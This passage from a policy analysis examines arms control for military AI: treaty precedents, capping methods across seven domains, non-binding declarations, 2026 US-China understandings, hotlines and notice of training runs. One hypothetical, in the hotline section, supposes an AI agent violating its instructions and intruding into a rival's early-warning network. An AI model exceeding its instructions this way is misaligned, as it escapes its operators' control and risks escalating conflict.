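The Novichok nerve agents tested this arrangement. They were not in the convention's schedules, although a Soviet chemist had revealed their existence in 1992, before states signed the convention in January 1993. In March 2018 attackers used one against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The agent was already illegal as a weapon, so the convention's members didn't need a new ban. In November 2019 they agreed to add Novichok-type agents to the schedules, the first chemicals they had ever added, and the change took effect in June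 2020.

### Four methods applied to seven domains

These precedents suggest four methods: a closed list, a frozen proxy, a clause for future technology, and a ban by purpose with a list that members can amend. The table applies each to seven military uses of AI.

| Domain | Closed list could name | Proxy to freeze | New route a future clause must catch | Purposes a ban would still permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
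| Cyber-offence | Agents that take over networks unaided | None that a rival can see | General agents given hacking tools | Testing one's own defences |
| Targeting | Munitions that choose their targets | Launchers | Armed ground robots | Stopping an invasion |
| Submarine detection | Seabed sensor networks | Sensors and survey ships | Satellites that detect wakes | Protecting ports and convoys |
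| Missile defence | Software that directs interceptors | Interceptors and large radars | Lasers | Defending a city |
| Command planning | Programs that draft campaign plans | None | Civilian planning software | Supply and disaster relief |
| Biological design | Models trained on dangerous virus data | None | Models that need no such data | Vaccines |
| Influence operations | Automated foreign propaganda | Number of false accounts | Persuasive personal assistants | Public information |

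A closed list is clear, but a state can develop any use that isn't on it. The revoked American executive order set a separate threshold for biology, which was in effect a list with one entry. Freezing a proxy, such as the number of interceptors, works best where the AI depends on large hardware, as in missile defence, though software can still make each interceptor more effective.

A clause like Statement D would be weaker for AI than it was for lasers. Deploying a laser in space takes years, which gives other states time to object, but a state can deploy a hacking agent the same day it finishes testing it. The clause would therefore have to restrict development, which is harder to observe than deployment and overlaps more with civilian research.

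### How strong is the evidence that any domain is decisive?

Among military uses of AI, targeting has the strongest evidence of a direct effect on the battlefield, because of the drone guidance used in Ukraine. But both sides have adapted to this guidance, and neither has won the war with it.

Cyber-offence has the best test results, but the tests used simulated networks with no human defenders, and nobody has shown that hacking alone could defeat a major military power.

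Submarine detection and missile defence could matter more than either because they threaten a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The standard for success is also much higher. If a rival has eight submarines at sea and a network has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, it will find all eight only 43 per cent of the time, assuming the chances are independent. An attacker who misses one could still lose several cities. No public evidence shows that AI has brought either technology close to that standard.

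AI command planning might improve everything an army does, but a commander can't easily separate its effect from that of better troops or supplies. AI might also help design a more dangerous pathogen, but a disease that spreads back to the attacker is a poor tool for conquest. Language models can change people's opinions in experiments, but making a government surrender is much harder.

Judging each domain separately may also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose a rival has 1,000 nuclear warheads. If AI-assisted detection lets an attacker destroy 90 per cent of them, 100 survive. If missile defences then stop 90 per cent of those, ten get through. Neither system would be decisive alone, but together they might tempt a reckless government to strike first. A treaty that capped only one would still reduce that danger considerably, because without the missile defences all 100 surviving warheads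 would get through.

### Which domains are both worth capping and possible to cap?

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth offer two criteria for choosing which military uses to cap. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the American think tank CNAS, they argue that arms control succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "horribleness", which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and danger to political or strategic stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it, whether others can verify their compliance, and how many states have to join.

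They consider military value the most important factor in desirability. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but states have kept them because they are so useful. This is a problem for a treaty meant to prevent dominance, because any narrow system that could give its owner a decisive advantage would be both the most important to cap and the hardest for its owner to give up.

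The framework in Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* allows for exceptions. Examples include American and Soviet treaties on valuable weapons, which had complicated rules but needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. Fear that the other side would respond in kind also encouraged restraint. Caps on AI would have a better chance where the United States and China both feel threatened and few other countries have the technology.

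The ratings below are judgments based on these criteria.

| Domain | Reason for restraint | Clear rule | Verification | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Strong | Difficult | Very poor | Many |
| Targeting | Moderate | Possible for large munitions | Fair for large munitions | Many |
| Submarine detection | Strong | Possible for agreed sea areas | Poor | Few |
| Missile defence | Strong | Possible for interceptors and radars | Good | Few |
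| Command planning | Weak, except for nuclear command | Difficult | Very poor | Many |
| Biological design | Strong | Clear for weapons, difficult for models | Poor | Nearly all |
| Influence operations | Moderate | Difficult | Poor | Many |

Missile defence is the strongest candidate for a cap, largely because inspectors could count interceptors and radars without examining the AI. A cap would still be hard to negotiate. The United States left the last treaty limiting missile defences, and in 2025 it announced plans for Golden Dome, a new national defence that would include interceptors in space. The case for restraint is similar for submarine detection, but a cap would be much harder to verify. Cyber-offence shows the limits of choosing this way, since it is one of the capabilities a rival would most want to cap, and a cap on it would be one of the hardest to verify.

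Scharre and Lamberth suggest capping a weapon's visible features even when the worry is its AI. If states fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, they could ban all armed small drones, whatever software they run. Such a ban would be easier to check, but armies would also lose remotely piloted drones. Both sides in the war in Ukraine depend on those, so it is probably too late for such a ban. Scharre and Lamberth note that states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their forces rely on it. However, states also know least at that stage about whether the weapon matters.

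### A rule based on purpose

Early rules often fail because their drafters guess wrongly about technical details. CNAS gives the example of an 1899 ban on firing poison gas in projectiles. During the First World War, Germany released chlorine from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend rules about intent for weapons that don't exist yet. The ban on blinding lasers, for instance, covers weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power or wavelength.

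A similar rule for AI might bar any state from developing or using an AI system to disable another member's nuclear forces. This would cover cyberattacks on launch systems, networks that track missile submarines, and programs that find mobile missile launchers on land. None of the seven domains explicitly names the last of these, so a closed list would have to add it later.

Proving a violation would be much harder. A navy that tracks every submarine near its coast can say it is protecting merchant ships, and that may be true, but the same model also finds missile submarines. The expert group on autonomous weapons avoided this problem by basing its definition on what the weapons can do, whatever their owner intends.

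The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the types and quantities of toxic chemicals to fit their declared purpose, which makes intent easier to judge. Ten tonnes of nerve agent, for example, is more than a laboratory needs for medical research. For some AI, the amount and location of hardware could provide similar evidence. If a navy says its sensor network protects two ports, 60 sensors near the harbours would fit that purpose, but 600 in a rival's patrol area would not. Software doesn't provide this evidence, because one copy of a hacking agent is enough for either research or an attack.

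A more basic problem with applying this approach to military AI is that most governments don't accept a ban on using AI to defend a country, find enemy tanks or plan a campaign. The convention can treat almost every hostile purpose as illegal because most governments accept that nobody should use poison as a weapon. For military AI, the forbidden purpose has to be much narrower, and a state can usually describe its system as serving a permitted one.

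Even the chemical rule left room for dispute, because the convention permits some toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. Members didn't decide until 2021 that spraying such chemicals was inconsistent with the law-enforcement exception, and Russia opposed it.

The ban on blinding lasers worked partly because armies gave up little. They can still use lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily, which serve much the same military purpose. A ban on using AI against nuclear forces might be acceptable for a similar reason if states could keep other uses of AI. But a government that hoped to survive a nuclear war by destroying its enemy's missiles would be giving up much more than armies did when they accepted the laser ban.

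### Changing the list later

Drafters can plan for mistakes by including a review clause. The Washington treaty provided for a conference about eight years after it took effect to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". The ABM Treaty required a review every five years. These clauses gave states an occasion to change the rules, but the states still had to agree on any change.

| Gap or dispute | Start | Result | Time |
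|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | February 1922 | Limits signed in April 1930 | 8 years |
| Missiles with several warheads | May 1972 | Limits signed in June 1979 but never ratified | 7 years |
| Testing of space-based missile defences | October 1985 | United States dropped its broad interpretation in 1993 | 8 years |
| Novichok agents missing from the schedules | January 1993 | Addition took effect in June 2020 | 27 years |

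The change to the chemical schedules took 27 months if measured from the Salisbury attack instead. The convention's formal procedure allows a faster change. If the executive council recommends a proposal and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days later. Including the time allowed for the council's review, the process can take about 14 months even without an objection. In the Novichok case, members also had to reconcile a proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands with one from Russia.

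A treaty on military AI could act faster by letting any member propose a six-month pause on deploying a new kind of system while experts examined it. The pause would have to start automatically, or the system's owner could delay it until deployment was complete. But a lagging state could then hold up its rival with repeated proposals. Negotiators might limit each side to one pause a year, or require support from a panel whose members both sides had approved.

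The 1930 naval treaty was flexible in a different way. Its "escalator clause" let the United States, Britain or Japan exceed its own limits if an outside power's warship building threatened its security, and the other two could then increase theirs in proportion. A similar clause would help if a country outside an AI treaty suddenly built thousands of autonomous munitions, but not if a treaty member built a new kind of weapon that no limit covered.

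The hardest choice is whether a majority may add a domain to the treaty over one state's objection. The United States and China would probably refuse to join under such a rule, because each could lose a capability it had never agreed to cap. But if a single state can veto an addition, whichever of the two is ahead in the new domain can block it. Even a treaty both accept may not last long enough for reviews to correct it. Japan walked out of the next naval conference in London on 15 January 1936, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts, and the Washington limits expired at the end of that year.

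## Declarations and confidence-building measures in place of caps

No government has accepted a cap on its military AI, but governments have accepted declarations, summit statements and talks. Several of these are *confidence-building measures*, which make states less likely to misread each other without limiting their capabilities. Other examples are notifications and hotlines. The expert group on autonomous weapons has until 2028 to recommend a legal form for its own instrument.

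### Principles for armed forces

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. Under its ten measures, senior officials should oversee high-consequence systems, and each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses". Armed forces should test a system throughout its life and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states also agree to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures.

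*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary, explains how little the declaration gives other states. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration. It isn't legally binding and adds no duties under international law. One measure requires methods and data that defence personnel can audit, but this means a state's own personnel, so rivals get no right to inspect them. Its scope is also very wide, since "military AI capabilities" includes payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons.

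Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) puts the number at 54 by March 2024. China did not endorse it, as Wang reported for the South China Morning Post. The Blaze, an American news site, lists Brazil, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the other states that did not.

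The declaration lost some content before these endorsements. The United States removed the original version's norms on nuclear weapons, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). The February text also asked states to consider how the practices should apply to exports of military AI, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* shows, but the final text doesn't mention exports.

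An air force with 2,000 loitering munitions that attack without approval could follow all ten measures. It would test the munitions, train the crews, complete a legal review and fit an off switch, but its neighbour would still face 2,000 munitions, and they would work better than before.

The requirement for well-defined uses fits narrow systems better than general ones, because a model that drafts plans, writes code and answers questions has no single use to define. This gives armed forces that take the requirement seriously a mild reason to prefer narrow systems, which a limit on general AI leaves uncapped.

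### Fewer signatures at A Coruña

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. About 60 states endorsed the outcome at each of the first two, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The United States backed the Seoul document, but China did not. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states present signed on the day, not including the United States or China. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsing states. Russia, India and Israel are also not on that list.

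The REAIM (2026) outcome text is more specific in places than the American declaration. Software that advises commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". States should keep audit trails and a way to report incidents. The text also invites them to consider visits to one another's facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. But all these confidence-building measures are voluntary, and visits and information sharing depend on what a state considers consistent with its national security.

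The fall from about 60 endorsements to 45 might mean that states drop out as a text becomes more concrete. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. But delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe, so the fall is only weak evidence that concrete texts lose support. The Dutch defence minister described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to observe them. A voluntary text without inspections does not remove that fear.

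### American and Chinese accounts of their agreements

President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the most precise statement the two countries have made on military AI, but it does not cover the warning systems and intelligence reports that a leader would rely on. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an AI that launches nuclear weapons, yet have made no formal commitment to renounce one.

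At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

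| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | An "SI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for "SI incidents" | More dialogue, joint prevention of "misuse and abuse", and AI "under human control" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No "major military operation" without a human involved | Prevention of security risks, and AI "under human control" |

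War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence website, quotes the September wording from both governments' summaries. For Shenzhen, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's words and a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. China used nearly the same phrase both times, and the phrase could apply to chatbots as well as missiles. Only the American account of Shenzhen refers to military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Other states can't easily hold China to words that its government hasn't published.

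Bessent's wording is also inconsistent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, which would include a drone's choice to target one truck. He then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would probably exclude that choice. The word "involved" is also weak. If an officer pressed one button and 2,000 munitions spent the next hour choosing their own targets, the army would have kept to the understanding because a human launched the operation.

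The understanding would be a functional cap if it had a definition and some means of checking, but at present it has neither. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, again without details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

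It is unclear whether the two sides have held a formal session of the dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, according to the American summary from September. Bessent said on the eve of the Shenzhen trip that the dialogue had begun. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the two sides planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Yet neither WGCU's nor VOA's account of the trip mentions a formal session, and WGCU describes the results mostly as agreements to keep talking.

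### Two Cold War measures

In *War on the Rocks*, the analyst Lonergan argues that the September agreements make more sense as confidence-building measures. Lonergan says they are not arms control, because they have no verification or enforcement and wouldn't slow either country's AI or change the balance between them. For evidence of what confidence-building measures can do, Lonergan looks to the Cold War, where two examples had very different results.

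**Incidents at sea.** In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed and crowded each other, and some collided. A May 1972 agreement between the two governments required captains to keep clear enough to avoid a collision and to signal what they were doing. It barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each navy also warned, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger shipping. The agreement did not limit how many ships each side had or where they could sail.

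Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints, even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The Soviet Union denied that the American ships had a right to be in that part of the sea, and rules on safe manoeuvring couldn't settle that dispute.

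**Notice of exercises.** In 1986, 35 states meeting in Stockholm agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers if at least 17,000 troops took part. A state could also demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse. American officers carried out the first inspection, near Minsk, in August 1987. The Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, later lowered the thresholds to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks for notice and 13,000 troops or 300 tanks for observers.

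States could avoid scrutiny by staying, or claiming to stay, below those thresholds. In 2017 Belarus and Russia declared about 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, 300 fewer than the number that required observers, and Western officials thought the real number was far higher. States also didn't have to give prior notice of exercises they held without telling their own troops in advance. When Ukraine invoked the document in February 2022 to ask about the Russian forces on its border, Russia did not answer. In 2023, as Lonergan notes, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces.

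Lonergan argues that departures from agreed behaviour can give early warning. Russia's silence in February 2022 fits that claim, although satellite images had already shown its troops.

The naval rules lasted longer partly because each side could easily see whether the other was following them. A captain could see a gun turn towards his ship. Both navies also had crews at risk. A similar agreement could suit uncrewed ships and aircraft, and Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed one for autonomous systems in 2021. It would not suit hacking agents, because their approach isn't visible in the same way.

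### Nuclear command, infrastructure and a hotline

Proposals that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published in September 2026, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, deal with hacking more directly. Both took part in an unofficial US-China dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their main ideas:

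- Sisson would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or attack nuclear command systems by itself, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare.
- Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy.
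- He proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The first two take the form of functional caps and are narrow enough that a state could accept them without giving up much. But a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network can't tell from the intrusion whether a person or a program started it. The red line would therefore work mainly as an instruction from each state to its own forces.

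A hotline might help with the same incident. Suppose an American agent violates its instructions and enters a Chinese early-warning network. Washington could call and explain that it was an accident, but it would make the same call if the attack were deliberate. The explanation would be more credible if Washington also shared details such as the addresses the agent is using and the method it used to break in. China could then block the agent, and the United States would lose a secret tool that a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to give up.

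The record of hotlines is mixed. The United States used its 1963 line to Moscow during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American election, President Obama used it to warn President Putin about interference in the vote. The existing US-China military line has worked less well. Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that Chinese officials won't communicate until the top leadership has chosen a response, which can take days. A government might have only minutes to respond in the incidents that worry Sisson and Jiang.

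A dedicated line won't solve this unless the officer who answers is authorized to speak. The two governments could agree on a few messages that the officer may send without first asking for permission, such as "we are investigating and have ordered no attack". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, which would be a natural place for such a rule.

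### One stray munition, and 1,999 others

Suppose again that a state has 2,000 loitering munitions, half of which would hit their targets. During an exercise one of them mistakes a neighbour's patrol boat for a target and sinks it.

If the state has only signed a declaration on human control and opened a hotline, it can still explain the accident within the hour, point to the notice it gave of the exercise, and order the other munitions back to base. The neighbour may believe the explanation. But the state still has 1,999 munitions, enough for about 1,000 hits in a surprise attack, because the declaration doesn't limit how many it can keep.

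If the two states have only a cap of 500 munitions, the neighbour has to fear at most about 250 hits. But the cap doesn't help on the day of the accident, because sinking the boat doesn't put the state over its limit and inspectors who count munitions can't tell the neighbour whether the strike was deliberate.

### Preparation for caps, or a way to avoid them

These are different problems, so a state could reasonably want both kinds of agreement. The dispute is whether accepting the weaker kind makes the stronger kind more likely.

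Supporters can cite the 1986 Stockholm agreement. States that accepted inspections of military exercises under it accepted inspections of tanks under the CFE treaty four years later, when they already had some practice in counting units and receiving foreign officers. Jiang's shared definition would be useful in an AI treaty, as would an incident channel whose staff know one another. Perry World House adds that some AI testing practices are public because of the technology's commercial origins, so an agreement could refer to them more easily than to secret programmes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Officials could develop such scenarios now, before states agree to any limit.

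The Stockholm agreement does not clearly show that confidence-building measures lead to limits, though. Mikhail Gorbachev's change of Soviet policy helps to explain both Stockholm and the CFE, and the CFE might have followed without Stockholm. The naval agreement is a counterexample, because it worked reasonably well for decades and never led to limits on the two fleets.

The opposing view is that governments use non-binding agreements to relieve pressure for binding ones. CNAS, which favours the Political Declaration, describes it as part of an American preference for "responsible use" over full bans. The declaration's text leaves talks elsewhere unaffected and doesn't prevent an endorsing state from supporting a treaty. But in November 2026, Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding as a major achievement in the same week that the United States opposed binding rules in Geneva. Lonergan,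 who supports confidence-building measures, warns that negotiating them can become an end in itself.

On this evidence, the content of a measure matters more than its legal status. A promise to act responsibly gives other states nothing to check. The Stockholm rules weren't legally binding either, but under them states provided dates, places and troop numbers that others could compare with what they saw. Such measures are more likely to prepare for a cap, and they lose less value if no cap follows.

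### Notice of large training runs

For AI, a similar measure would be advance notice of large training runs. The revoked American executive order relied on companies' reports to their own government, and MIRI's draft treaty combines reports to an international body with limits. An exchange of notices between the United States and China without any limit would be an intermediate step. The version below is hypothetical and borrows from Stockholm:

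1. Each government gives 42 days' notice of any run expected to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on its territory.
2. The notice includes the site, the start date, the expected computation and whether the model is for civilian or military use.
3. The government reports the actual computation within a week of the end.
4. Further training of an existing model counts together with the original run.

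At the H100 speed used in the earlier estimates, 100,000 chips reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days. The other side would therefore learn of the run 71 days before training ended. It could use that time to ask questions, but it would have no right to stop the run or visit the site. Daley would go further and let each side monitor the other's declared runs.

The main benefit of issuing notices for several years is that both governments would have to decide what counts as one run, who reports when a company trains abroad, and what to do when the actual figure is double the forecast. A cap would need the same decisions, and officials could make them while mistakes still had smaller consequences. The notices would also provide a baseline for choosing the level of a cap.

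States could cheat in similar ways to those used under the Vienna Document. They could declare 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to stay out of the system, or split one project between two companies. A lenient exception for urgent work would create the same loophole as the Vienna Document's exception for unannounced exercises. If a company later sold a model that looked too capable for the declared runs, the other side would have reason to question the declaration, but it would have no such evidence about a military model that never left its data centre.

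Notice of training runs could also make competition worse. A government that learns of a very large run 71 days before it ends may order a larger one. The leading country also has less to gain from notice, and Trump said after the September summit, "I'm not looking to open it up." A notice would reveal much less than shared research, and companies announce many of their models anyway, but a rival would still learn when to expect the next advance.

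The measure would do very little about narrow military systems, because the hypothetical submarine-detection network and drone vision model both fall far below the threshold. States that wanted early practice in capping narrow systems would do better to exchange yearly figures for large autonomous munitions, with photographs of each type, as the CFE members did for tanks.
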